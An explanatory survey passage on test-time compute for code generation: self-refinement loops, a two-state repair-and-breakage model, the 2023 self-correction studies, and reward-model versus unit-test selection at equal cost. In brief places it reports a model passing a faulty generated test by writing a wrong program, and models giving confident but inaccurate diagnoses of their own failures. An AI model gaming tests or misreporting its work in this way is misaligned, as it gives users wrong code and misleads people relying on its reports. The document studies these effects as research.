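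*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), on using coding agents to revive old software, reports an audit of its test suite that found 24 defects that rejected correct work and two that accepted incorrect work. The imbalance may be partly because developers notice wrongful rejections more easily. They see the problem when a reference solution fails its own tests, but they find a wrongful acceptance only when someone examines a program that passed.

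## Revising one answer in rounds

In self-refinement, the model rewrites a failed draft using feedback, and repeats this until the feedback lists no errors or the loop reaches its round limit. Selection by unit tests instead discards every program that fails, even one that is a single line away from being correct.

Chen and colleagues, who introduced Self-Debug, illustrate the loop with a database query that should list the customers who have both an order marked "On Road" and an order marked "Shipped". The first draft finds customers with either kind of order. The model describes the query in plain words, compares the description with the question and notices the difference. Its second draft looks for a single order with both marks, which can't exist, so the query returns an empty table. This empty result helps to expose the mistake, and the third draft finds the two groups of customers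 separately and keeps the names that appear in both.

### Where the feedback comes from

A model can criticize its own draft on any task. Researchers call revision based only on this criticism *intrinsic self-correction*. The criticism draws on the same knowledge as the draft, so the misunderstanding that caused an error can also keep the model from noticing it.

Running tests gives the model new information, but a failed test doesn't show what caused the failure. A stronger model or a person can explain the cause, but using either costs more.

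Some feedback that looks like a test result is only the model's prediction of what the program does. In one version of Self-Debug, the model traces the program's execution line by line without running it. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) trains a model to predict what its program will print and then to repair the program using that prediction. Early predictions may be poor, and the model could learn to ignore them, so training begins with real outputs and can switch to predicted ones later.

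### A two-state model

Suppose a draft is either right or wrong. In each round, the model repairs a wrong draft with probability a and breaks a right one with probability b. If p_t is the probability that the draft is right after t rounds, then

p_(t+1) = p_t(1 − b) + (1 − p_t)a.

The solution is

p_t = L − (1 − a − b)^t · (L − p_0), where L = a/(a + b).

The gap between current accuracy and the limit L therefore shrinks by the same factor every round. The table starts from the earlier example, in which 30% of first drafts are correct.

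| Rounds | a = 0.2, b = 0.05 | a = 0.2, b = 0.2 | a = 0.2, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 43% | 38% | 44% |
| 3 | 59% | 46% | 64% |
| 7 | 73% | 49% | 85% |
| Limit | 80% | 50% | 100% |

The limit does not depend on the starting accuracy. A model that starts at 90% has nine right answers for every wrong one, so with a = 0.2 and b = 0.05, revision breaks more answers than it repairs and accuracy falls towards 80%. Revision raises accuracy only if the starting accuracy is below a/(a + b).

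Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this formula in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it on eight models and eight datasets. They estimated a and b from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the measured curves. When they set the accuracy of Llama3-8B's first answers to values from 0% to 100%, every run converged to about the same accuracy.

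Their prompts contained only the latest answer. If the prompt also includes earlier drafts and feedback, as in Self-Refine, a and b may change from round to round.

The average repair rate can also fall because some problems are harder for the model to repair than others. Suppose b = 0 and the model starts at 30% on every problem, but a is 0.4 on half of them and 0 on the other half. Accuracy after one round is 44%, the same as if a were 0.2 everywhere. After three rounds it is 57%, compared with 64% for a uniform a, and it levels off at 65% rather than 100%. The drafts that are still wrong after a few rounds are mostly the ones the model can't repair. Yang and colleagues found nearly constant rates for Llama3-8B over their five rounds, so this effect may be small in short loops.

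Trusted tests remove b. If every correct program passes the tests and the loop stops at the first pass, the model never gets the chance to rewrite a correct draft. Accuracy is then

1 − (1 − p_0)(1 − a)^t.

If a equals p_0, this is the coverage of t + 1 independent samples, so a rewrite helps more than a fresh attempt only when a is greater than p_0.

Tests that accept some wrong programs limit the loop's accuracy, however many rounds it runs. Suppose 30% of first drafts are correct and 3% are wrong but pass the tests, and each rewrite of a failing draft has a 20% chance of being correct and a 2% chance of being wrong but passing. The loop eventually stops on every problem, but on 9% of them it stops with a wrong program.

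A test with a wrong expected output may do more harm in a revision loop than in selection, where other tests can outweigh it. For example, the earlier generated test expects 7 for [7, 7, 4]. Program B, which is correct, returns 4 and fails. The error message then gives 7 as the expected output, and the model can pass the test by writing program A. This is a risk for systems such as AlphaCodium, which Wang and colleagues describe as revising programs using both visible and generated tests.

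### Four studies from 2023

Four papers from 2023 seem to contradict one another. Two reported that models improve their own answers. A third reported that models cannot correct their own reasoning, and a fourth reported that repairing programs is often little better than writing new ones.

Madaan and colleagues tested Self-Refine, in which a model revises its answer using its own feedback, on seven tasks. With GPT-4, the share of programs that the model sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. On a task that requires a text containing up to 30 given words, the score rose from 15.0% to 45.0%. For chat responses, judges chose between the first response and the refined one, and preferred the first in 25.4% of cases and the refined one in 74.6%. The 49-point difference between these shares is therefore not comparable to the gains on the other two tasks.

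Scores on school mathematics hardly improved, from 92.9% to 93.1%. The models seldom noticed their errors, and ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good for 94% of the mathematics answers. They could repair some of those errors when an outside source indicated whether the current answer was wrong, and scores then rose by 5 points or more.

Self-Debug's gains also depended on the feedback. On database queries, with no unit tests, having the model explain its own query added 2 to 3 points. With tests, Self-Debug gained up to 12 points on translating programs from C++ to Python and on short Python exercises. Each of the 560 translation problems came with ten tests, all visible, and the model revised only programs that failed at least one, so revision could not make a program that passed all ten worse.

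In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues measured how much such protection matters. They ran up to two rounds of review and revision on benchmarks including CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. In one condition, the loop stopped as soon as the answer matched the correct label. In the other, the model's own review determined whether it kept its answer.

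| Model and benchmark | First answer | Stopping on the correct label | Own judgement, one round | Own judgement, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

The gains with labels are less impressive than they look. Each CommonSenseQA question has five options, so picking an untried option at random whenever the label showed an error would fix half the wrong answers in two rounds and raise GPT-3.5's score to 87.9%.

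GPT-3.5's drop in accuracy without labels is far too large to be noise. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often seem relevant to the question, so asking the model to find problems with its answer pushes it to switch. GPT-4 was tested on 200 questions per benchmark, and its losses on CommonSenseQA amount to only four or five questions.

Huang and colleagues also found a flaw in one of Self-Refine's comparisons. On the task with up to 30 given words, the first prompt did not clearly tell the model to use all the words, but the feedback step checked for missing ones. With that prompt, refinement had raised ChatGPT's score from 44.0% to 67.0%. When they put the full requirement in the first prompt, a single answer scored 81.8%, and refining it lowered the score to 75.1%.

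Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, tested whether repairing a failed program works better than writing a new one. A model wrote several first drafts, and for each failing draft it received the error message, explained the fault and wrote a repair. A program counted as successful if it passed the task's full set of tests. The baseline used the same total number of programs, all written from scratch. On 300 tasks from the APPS benchmark, GPT-4 solved 1.05 times as many tasks as the baseline with ten first drafts and one repair of each failing draft. With two first drafts and ten repairs of each failing draft, it solved 0.97 times as many.

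Better explanations of the faults helped more than further repairs. When a stronger model explained the faults, weaker models did better at every budget than with self-repair or fresh sampling. Sixteen people also explained the faults in 40 of GPT-4's failing programs. GPT-4's repairs passed all tests 33.3% of the time with its own explanations and 52.6% with the human ones. On the hardest tasks, the rates were 3.7% and 14.7%.

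The studies differ in what protected a correct answer and what the loop had to beat.

| Study | Feedback | Protection for correct answers | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madaan and colleagues | The model's own | The model's judgement | One first answer |
| Chen and colleagues | Explanations, with test results where available | Visible tests where available | The program before debugging |
| Huang and colleagues | The model's own | The model's judgement, or correct labels | One first answer |
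| Olausson and colleagues | Test results and an explanation | The full test suite | The same number of fresh programs |

These differences explain most of the conflict. A missing word or a slow loop is easy to spot in a finished answer, so the model's own feedback can raise a without raising b much. A faulty step in a calculation is harder to spot, and a prompt that demands criticism may then lead the model to change right answers. Tests that every correct program passes set b to zero, which explains why Self-Debug gained most where it had them. Olausson and colleagues' loop had the same protection, but it was compared with a much stronger baseline than a single program, and GPT-4 repaired programs only slightly more often than it succeeded on a new attempt.

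Chen and colleagues also report that Self-Debug could match baselines with more than ten times as many samples, which still disagrees with the results of Olausson and colleagues. Where no tests were available, though, Chen and colleagues' baselines used a majority vote over outputs to choose a program. Olausson and colleagues counted a task as solved if any fresh program passed, which is much harder to beat.

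### Repair and breakage in newer models

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) measured a and b directly for 29 open-weight models that revised their own answers once, without outside feedback. The tasks were GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (inferring causes from correlations). The table shows some of the results, with break-even points calculated from Zhang's counts.

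| Model and task | First answer | Wrong answers repaired (a) | Right answers broken (b) | Break-even, a/(a + b) | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92% | 86.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 40.1% | 3.3% | 92% | 77.8% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 94% | 87.6% |
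| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | 88.2% |

Llama-3.1-70B corrected the same share of its wrong answers as Llama-3.1-8B and changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still fell because its initial accuracy was above its break-even point, so it lost more right answers than it gained. Strong models therefore have the least to gain from intrinsic self-correction, even when they are better at it.

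The large gain for Llama-3.1-8B is somewhat suspect. Its first-answer accuracy of 17.4% on school mathematics is very low for this model, so the second prompt may have made up for a poor first prompt, as in the Self-Refine case.

Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of Zhang's 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of 28 on BoolQ. Zhang also tried five revision prompts on BoolQ with 11 models, keeping the first answers fixed. All five prompts lowered average accuracy, and a neutral prompt lowered it least. Prompts that pressed the model to change its answer mostly added harmful changes.

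A cautious rule can protect correct answers by preventing changes. One setup asked OLMo-3-7B to reply KEEP or CHANGE and treated unclear replies as KEEP. Revision fixed no wrong answers and spoiled no correct ones, so the score stayed at 533 out of 1,319.

Zhang also trained classifiers to decide, from the first answer alone, whether to revise it. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but selective revision produced none of this gain. Zhang calls these results exploratory because it can't be confirmed from the records that every classifier was tested on fresh questions. A developer should compare such a classifier with both never revising and always revising.

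### Training models to revise

The models in the 2023 studies had no special training in revision, but developers have since used reinforcement learning to teach it. Rewarding only the final answer can produce *behaviour collapse*, in which the model writes the best first draft it can and then barely changes it. A model trained on a fixed collection of old mistakes also may not learn to fix the ones it makes now. *Toward Executable Multi-framework Front-end Code Generation with Self-Correction* (2026) cites SCoRe, which trains in two stages, as an answer to both problems.

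*MM-ReCoder* (2026) trains a model in two stages to write code that reproduces a chart. In the first stage, the model writes one draft, receives feedback on it and then writes several different revisions of it. Because the revisions share a starting point, differences in their rewards reflect the quality of the revision. The current model writes the drafts, so they get better during training and become harder to improve. The second stage trains draft and revision together. Training covers only two turns, but the finished model can continue for more.

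For ordinary programming, several methods use test results in training. RLEF rewards a model for programs that work after several attempts with execution feedback. μCode trains the model to imitate good programs that a learned verifier picks from such attempts. *MURPHY* (2025) adapts GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, so that the model learns from failed attempts followed by feedback and a repair. With Qwen3-4B on LiveCodeBench, it reports gains of 4.4 points on medium problems and 4.2 on hard ones at the fifth iteration.

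In the two-state model, such training should raise a, lower b or both. It can also improve the first draft, as it did with MM-ReCoder, so a higher final score doesn't by itself show that a model has become better at revising. Counting repairs and breakages separately, as Zhang did, would show whether it has.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that almost every new refinement system uses an outside signal, such as program execution, a search result or a formal solver. Methods that rely only on the model's own judgment have become rare, but they retain some value when the model rechecks explicit requirements, which fits Self-Refine's better results. The survey also describes a study of literary translation in which refinement mainly improved fluency, style and terminology. Gains in faithfulness to the original were smaller and less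 consistent, so a revised answer can read better without being more correct.

### Agents over many turns

An *agent* is a model that uses tools such as a terminal or a web browser and sees the result of each action before choosing the next. This is a long form of self-refinement in which much of the feedback comes from the tools.

Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, tested the effect of making agents work for longer. Their benchmark has 496 tasks in coding, web search, tool use and reasoning over long documents. For five models, they set target lengths for the conversation, counting everything the model had written and every tool result. Whenever an agent tried to finish early, the system prompted it to continue. They started a new run from the beginning for each target length.

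Accuracy usually rose at first and then levelled off, fluctuated or fell. In some cases it fell from the start. The turning point differed between models and kinds of task, so the study gives no general best number of turns. Its most detailed example is Qwen3-235B on 189 search tasks. Accuracy improved significantly at each step from 64,000 to 112,000 tokens. From 112,000 to 128,000, the team could not confirm a further gain, but the result doesn't establish a decline.

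Individual tasks often switched between solved and unsolved as the conversation grew longer. Li and colleagues give two explanations: the accumulated history interferes with reasoning that was right before, and separate runs differ by chance. Single runs can't distinguish these explanations, because even an agent with a constant 50% chance of solving a task would switch between neighbouring lengths half the time.

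Accuracy rose when the agent summarised its progress before each turn, and also when GPT-5 criticised the agent's work. But in tests of both methods with two models on coding and tool use, accuracy still eventually levelled off or fell.

The rule against finishing early makes these results understate how well agents would do in ordinary use. An agent that has found the right answer must keep working, and each extra turn could make the answer wrong. In *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents*, OPPO AI Agent Team (2025) concluded from its own experiments that agents need to know when to reflect.

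The five models also date from 2025, and newer agents work for much longer. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tests Codex with GPT-5.5, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and two other agents on 14 open-ended problems, such as speeding up code for graphics processors, with a budget of 100 million tokens for each problem. An automatic evaluator can score every intermediate solution. A loop with access to such scores can return its best version instead of its last, so extra turns may waste computation but can't lower the final score.

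### Why later rounds stop helping

If a and b stay constant and add up to less than 1, accuracy on a single problem moves towards its limit without changing direction. An average that rises and then falls must therefore come from a mixture of problems or from rates that change as the loop continues. The rates can change for several reasons.

*Repeated errors.* The model may carry the same misunderstanding through the draft, the feedback and the rewrite. If it overlooks lists in which the largest value occurs twice, it will write program A, find nothing wrong with it and perhaps write it again. Olausson and colleagues read GPT-4's explanations of its failing programs and judged 32 of 80 plainly inaccurate, compared with 7 of 80 written by people. People expressed uncertainty in seven explanations, while GPT-4 never did. A confident but wrong diagnosis goes into the next prompt and can steer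 the rewrite away from the real fault.

Revising reduces variety because a rewrite usually stays close to the previous draft. This is a handicap when the whole approach is wrong, which probably explains why ten first drafts with one repair each did better than two first drafts with ten repairs each. With more first drafts, it is more likely that at least one is close enough to a correct program to repair.

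Each round adds a draft and its feedback to the context, and an agent's tool results add much more. The model then has to find the relevant facts among old errors and abandoned plans. But removing the history could lead the model to repeat mistakes, which is why Self-Refine includes it. A summary is a compromise between keeping the history and removing it. The self-execution method instead has the model predict a program's output in a separate context, which keeps each prompt short.

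*Breaking correct answers.* Without a reliable check, b stays above zero in every round. Saving every draft and returning the one that passes the most trusted tests keeps a later mistake from replacing a better earlier draft. If only the model itself can judge the drafts, choosing among them is as hard as judging the last one.

Most of the benefit comes early, even when nothing goes wrong. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.05, the distance to the limit halves about every 2.4 rounds. In the Self-Refine experiments, the score on the task with up to 30 given words rose by 11.3, 6.4 and 3.0 points in the first three rounds. These gains shrank by roughly the same factor each round, as the formula predicts. For code optimisation, the gains were 5.0, 0.9 and 0.9 points.

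A developer can choose the number of rounds by running one round on a few hundred labelled problems and counting repairs and breakages. If the first answers are already more accurate than a/(a + b), the best number of rounds is probably zero. If they are less accurate, the formula can roughly forecast the next few rounds, but a long loop needs to be measured directly because the repair and breakage rates may change.

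## Comparing the three methods at equal cost

Every reward-model score, generated test and round of revision uses computation that could have produced another candidate. A fair comparison therefore gives each method the same total computation and measures its accuracy.

### What each method costs

Zhu and colleagues write the time per problem for the two kinds of selection as

reward model: N·T_gen + N·T_RM

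unit tests: N·T_gen + M·T_test + N·M·T_exec

Here T_gen is the time to write one program, T_RM the time to score it, T_test the time to write one of M tests, and T_exec the time to run one program on one test. The same sums give a price if each T is a cost instead of a time. If the problem comes with tests, the middle term drops out because no tests need to be written.

Self-refinement needs no separate scorer, but its prompts get longer. If each prompt includes the full history, it contains one more explanation and one more draft than the previous prompt, so the total input the model processes grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds.

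To put numbers on this, suppose that the problem statement and each program are 400 tokens long, a test is 100 tokens, and each revision includes a 200-token explanation of the error. Let an input token cost a quarter as much as an output token. That is the ratio for three of the models priced by Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (a different team from the Yang and colleagues who tested the two-state formula). If one unit is the price of an output token, the costs are:

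- *A program*: 100 for reading the problem and 400 for writing, so 500.
- *A score*: 200 for reading the problem and the program, if the reward model is as large as the generator.
- *A test*: 100 for reading and 100 for writing, so 200.
- *A revision*: 800 for the first, and 150 more for each later one than for the one before.

A budget of 5,600 units then buys the following.

| Method | What the budget buys | Runs on generated tests | Output tokens written in sequence |
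|---|---|---|---|
| Selection by visible tests | 11 programs | none | 400 |
| Selection by reward model | 8 programs and 8 scores | none | 400 |
| Selection by generated tests | 8 programs and 8 tests | 64 | 400 |
| Self-refinement | 1 draft and 4 revisions | none | 2,800 |

The last column roughly measures waiting time. A system can write eight programs and eight tests in parallel, so the user waits about as long as for one program, plus the time to score or run them. Four revisions, written one after another, take about seven times as long.

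With reasoning models, reward-model scoring takes little compute relative to generating candidates. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and code to produce a 400-token program, a candidate uses 10,100 units, and a reward model that reads only the final program adds 2%. A test may still take a lot of compute if the same model reasons at length before writing it.

### The example pool at equal cost

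The next table applies these prices to the example pool, in which 30% of candidates are correct. The accuracies are calculated from the illustrative parameters in the earlier worked cases, not measured. The reward model overrates 1% of candidates. With generated tests, 3% of candidates are wrong but pass, however many tests there are. A revision repairs 20% of wrong drafts and breaks 5% of correct ones. In the last column, the loop stops when a draft passes the visible tests. Every correct draft passes them, and so do some wrong ones, which make up 3% of first drafts and 2% of rewrites.

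| Budget | Candidates | Reward model | Generated tests | Revisions | Revision, model's own judgement | Revision, stopping on visible tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 2 | 50% | 50% | 1 | 43% | 43% |
| 2,800 | 4 | 73% | 73% | 2 | 52% | 54% |
| 5,600 | 8 | 87% | 87% | 4 | 64% | 68% |
| 11,200 | 16 | 85% | 91% | 8 | 75% | 83% |
| 44,800 | 64 | 53% | 91% | 19 | 80% | 90% |

The two selectors are equally accurate with up to eight candidates. Their accuracy differs only when the pool is large enough to contain a program that is scored too highly, so comparing them at N = 8 would not reveal the difference at N = 64.

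Revision does worse than sampling at small budgets because each revision uses more compute than a new program and succeeds only 20% of the time, compared with 30% for a new program. If the problem has visible tests, sampling can use them too. With 5,600 units of compute, sampling could generate 11 programs and would then reach a 90% success rate, compared with 68% for four revisions.

How good would revision have to be to catch up? With tests that never err, 11 new programs all fail with probability 0.7^11. One draft and four revisions match this if

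0.7 × (1 − a)^4 = 0.7^11,

which gives a repair rate a of 59%, about twice the success rate of a new program.

### Reward models and generated tests on the same programs

Ma and colleagues compared the two selectors on pools of 100 programs per problem. The reward model was ArmoRM, a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters. The tests came from CodeRM-8B, their trained test writer, which they called 100 times per problem. They also ran CodeT's agreement rule with tests from Llama3.1-70B and the same number of calls. Part of their results:

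| Benchmark and generator | Random program | ArmoRM | CodeT | CodeRM-8B tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, Llama3-8B | 53.6% | 62.2% | 65.3% | 72.0% |
| HumanEval+, GPT-4o-mini | 83.0% | 83.5% | 85.3% | 86.4% |
| MBPP+, Llama3-8B | 49.2% | 48.4% | 59.2% | 66.7% |
| MBPP+, GPT-3.5 | 70.5% | 66.7% | 69.9% | 76.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, Llama3-8B | 12.0% | 13.1% | 12.6% | 15.2% |

The CodeRM-8B tests beat the reward model, ArmoRM, in all 12 combinations of benchmark and generator. On MBPP+, ArmoRM did worse than a random pick for three of the four generators, which fits the declines Gui and colleagues found on the same benchmark. Generated tests can also do worse than a random pick, as CodeT did by a small margin with GPT-3.5 on MBPP+.

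The comparison did not equalise compute. ArmoRM reads each program once. CodeRM-8B writes a commented Python class with several cases for each test, and every program then has to run against every class. By the figures above, if a test class is as long as a program, the tests would take three times as much compute as the scores. Including the 100 programs, the total would be about 110,000 units with tests and 70,000 with scores. The difference would be enough to generate and score 57 more programs, but these would probably not have helped much, because ArmoRM selected programs worse than chance, by almost 10 points on HumanEval+.

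A stronger objection is that ArmoRM had no special training on code. Zhu and colleagues address this in experiments where ReasonFlux-Coder-7B, which Wang and colleagues had trained with their CURE method, wrote eight programs and eight tests for each problem. On LiveCodeBench, selection by these tests reached 43.6%, compared with 37.7% for selection by a general-purpose reward model.

CodeScaler, which started from that reward model and was trained further on code, roughly matched the tests across four benchmarks. In Zhu and colleagues' separate comparison of training labels, however, it scored 41.3% on LiveCodeBench, about two points below the tests. Still, most of the general model's disadvantage seems to come from its training rather than from scoring programs without running them.

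CodeScaler was also about ten times faster. On 467 Codeforces problems with one graphics processor, selection took an average of 0.31 seconds per problem with the reward model and 3.20 seconds with tests. Writing the tests took about two thirds of the 3.20 seconds, and running them took the rest.

This tenfold difference excludes the time to generate the candidates, which both methods need. If generation took 10 seconds per problem, the totals would be 10.3 and 13.2 seconds, a difference of only 28%. The figures are also batch totals divided by the number of problems, so they measure throughput, not how long one user waits.

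The number of runs matters more as pools grow. If Zhu and colleagues' times increased in proportion, 100 programs and 100 tests would take 26 seconds of test writing and 173 seconds of execution per problem, compared with 4 seconds of scoring. Splitting the runs across many ordinary processors could make the wait far shorter, but unit-test selection would still need those processors and a safe place to run untrusted code.

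### Sampling, selection and debugging in one experiment

*Formalizing Test-Time Compute for Function-Level Code Generation* (Li, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) studied sampling, test-based selection and debugging together. In its main experiment, CodeLlama-7B-Instruct generated 50 programs for each problem.

| Selection | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random program | 30.2% | 41.9% | 13.3% |
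| One greedy program | 39.0% | 44.8% | 13.4% |
| Visible tests | 59.7% | 60.8% | 29.6% |
| Visible tests, then CodeT's rule | 58.7% | 58.9% | 29.9% |
| Visible tests, then agreement on outputs | 64.2% | 61.6% | 32.0% |
| Coverage | 76.2% | 72.0% | 44.1% |

Filtering on the visible tests closed 64% of the gap between a random pick and coverage on HumanEval+, and 53% on LiveCodeBench, even though problems had an average of only 2.8 and 2.5 visible tests, respectively. The MBPP+ result probably favours the filter slightly, since the one visible test there is also among the hidden tests.

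After the filter, the gain from further selection depended on which part of the generated tests the selector used. CodeT's rule, which uses the expected outputs, gave no clear gain. A simpler rule ignores the expected outputs, runs the programs on the generated inputs, and picks the program whose outputs most often match those of the others. This added 4.5 points on HumanEval+ and 2.4 on LiveCodeBench. Li and colleagues suggest that models make more mistakes when they have to write the outputs as well as the inputs.

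Some methods score programs without running them. On HumanEval+, the best of those tested reached 40.5%, barely above a single program generated by greedy decoding, and a learned scorer called CodeScore did no better than a random pick. These methods are older, so the results aren't evidence against a reward model like CodeScaler.

When debugging, the model received the results of running its program on the visible tests. The first round of debugging raised coverage, and later rounds added little. Li and colleagues then compared two ways of combining debugging with selection. One selects a program and debugs only that program, for up to three rounds. The other debugs all 50 programs for one round and then selects one.

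Debugging the selected program rarely helped, probably because that program usually passed the visible tests already, which ends the debugging loop. The filter had chosen a passing program whenever one existed. Debugging all the programs did better. With generated tests for selection, accuracy on HumanEval+ was 64.2% without debugging, 64.2% after debugging the selected program and 65.3% after debugging every program.

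The largest gains came on LiveCodeBench, in experiments where the selector could also use the inputs of hidden tests. Debugging every program raised accuracy from 40.6% to 46.8% for CodeLlama-13B and from 44.0% to 48.1% for CodeLlama-34B. For two stronger DeepSeek models it made almost no difference.

These gains took extra computation that sampling did not receive in the comparison. If 15 of the 50 programs are correct, up to 35 need debugging. Without a written explanation, each repair takes 600 units at the rates above, so the round uses up to 21,000 units, enough to generate 42 new programs. Li and colleagues did not test whether sampling 92 programs instead would have produced gains as large.

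### Revision and sampling at matched budgets

Olausson and colleagues found that repairs by GPT-4, a 2023 model, did about as well as the same number of new programs. Two papers from 2026 make similar comparisons with other models. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Llama 3.1 8B solved 79.9% of HumanEval problems in at least one of five independent attempts and 76.8% with repair, a difference of five problems. Repair became more competitive as models got stronger. The independent attempts also used a higher temperature, so the two methods differed in more than feedback.

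*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that best-of-N over parallel samples beat writing solutions in sequence on LiveCodeBench for Gemini 2.5 Flash and two smaller reasoning models. For Gemini, the advantage of parallel sampling was largest on hard questions. Gemini's sequential results improved with longer sequences when each solution depended only on the one before, but stayed flat when sequences kept the whole history, even though these contain more information and take more compute to process.

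The most careful token accounting comes from a study on mathematics. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) ran three rounds of Self-Refine on three Qwen2.5 models and counted every generated token, including the critiques. Mirzaei compared the results with a majority vote over as many independent answers as each model could generate with the same number of tokens. Each of the six combinations of model and benchmark had 150 questions.

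Self-Refine was less accurate than the vote in all six settings, by 3.6 to 6.3 points, and three of the differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a single answer was right 66.7% of the time and used 543 tokens. Self-Refine was right equally often but used 2,627 tokens, and a vote using that many tokens was right 73.0% of the time. In five of the six settings, accuracy after three rounds of revision was exactly the same as for a single greedy answer.

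Counting only generated tokens favours methods that reread their own text. Mirzaei reconstructed the input tokens for a related method, in which the model reads eight of its own answers and picks one. This method read 1.25 to 1.42 tokens for each token it wrote, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for voting. On one benchmark, it trailed voting by 7.7 points when only generated tokens were counted and by 9.1 points when input tokens were included. Self-Refine also rereads its drafts, so counting input tokens would probably increase its disadvantage too.

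A refinement loop can also use much less compute than its budget allows. Mirzaei tested Reflexion, a method in which the model checks its answer and tries again if it judges the answer wrong. The smallest model judged every answer correct and never tried again, so its accuracy and compute use were close to those of a single answer. A comparison that listed only the maximum number of rounds would have hidden this.

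Yang and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison on code with current models. They gave low-priced reasoning models 100 programming contest problems and measured the cost of every call in dollars. Even in a single attempt, a model could run its program on the visible examples before submitting it. They compared this with generating two programs and selecting one using the visible examples, generating three programs and using the same model as judge, and one round of Self-Refine. They tested two of the models with all four methods.

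| Method | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Cost per problem | Qwen3-Next-80B | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program | 99% | $0.013 | 76% | $0.019 |
| Two programs, visible examples | 99% | $0.027 | 82% | $0.038 |
| Three programs, model as judge | 96% | $0.077 | 75% | $0.080 |
| One round of revision | 98% | $0.017 | 76% | $0.025 |

Across five models, selecting programs with visible examples raised accuracy by 6.2 points on average. It corrected 31 of the 500 model-problem pairs and made none worse. Selecting with the judge lowered accuracy by 8.6 points, but much of this loss came from a software failure in which the judge often returned no usable choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases turned the loss into a gain of 3.6 points. On the same sets of three programs, selecting with visible examples gained 6.8 points and found a correct program in 453 of the 457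 cases where one existed.

Revision had the same maximum budget as the judge but used much less of it. For Qwen3-Next, it used only about a third more compute than generating a single program, probably because the first draft usually passed the critique, which ends the loop. The result is good evidence that one optional round did little for these two models, but it doesn't show how they would have done if revision had used the full budget.

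Test-time scaling also has to be compared with switching to a different model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 99 problems with one program per problem, and this cost less than using any of the methods with any of the other four low-priced models.

### Choosing how to divide a budget

A team that has settled on sampling must still decide how much to spend on checking. Iyengar, who derived the formula for accuracy with imperfect tests, also built a planner called SPLIT for this decision. It works in four steps:

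1. Sample a pilot set, typically 32 candidates for each of several dozen labelled problems, and record which are correct and which the verifier accepts.
2. Estimate how difficulty varies between problems, how often the verifier accepts right and wrong candidates, and how often repeated checks make the same mistake.
3. For each possible plan, work out how many candidates the budget buys. With budget B, a cost c per candidate and k checks per candidate at a cost of v each, N is B/(c + kv), rounded down.
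4. Predict the accuracy of every plan and choose the highest.

A plan can also mix several generators or change how strict the verifier is. The best plan depends on the compute budget. For example, suppose again that 30% of candidates are correct, and that generating a candidate and running a check each use one unit of compute. One check accepts 90% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones. If a candidate gets several checks, the majority decides, and the checks err independently. These rates are again illustrative.

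| Budget | One check | Three checks | Nine checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 43% (N = 2) | 29% (N = 1) | too expensive |
| 16 | 65% (N = 8) | 67% (N = 4) | 30% (N = 1) |
| 64 | 66% (N = 32) | 80% (N = 16) | 86% (N = 6) |

With a small budget, extra candidates help more than extra checks. Once the pool almost certainly contains a correct answer, more candidates no longer help, but more checks raise the maximum achievable accuracy. Extra checks help less when they repeat the same mistakes, so SPLIT estimates the correlation between checks.

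Iyengar tested the planner on stored samples from seven benchmarks, using half the problems in each for the pilot and the other half for scoring. The best version of SPLIT for each setting had accuracy 0.02 to 0.65 points below that of the best plan in hindsight. Every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting. For example, making one call to a language-model judge per candidate was within 0.1 points of the best plan on MATH-500, but 2.6 points below it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Making nine calls per candidate was 3.8 points below the best plan on GPQA.

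The advantage was smaller on code. On CodeContests, where visible tests selected among programs, SPLIT lost 0.6 points and always sampling from the strongest model lost 0.9. The difference was not statistically significant, so the simpler rule may be good enough when tests take little compute to run and one model is clearly best.

The best selector also changed with the task. Selection by a score that combines many weak judges and reward models reached 86% to 93% on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, the combined score reached about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge call.

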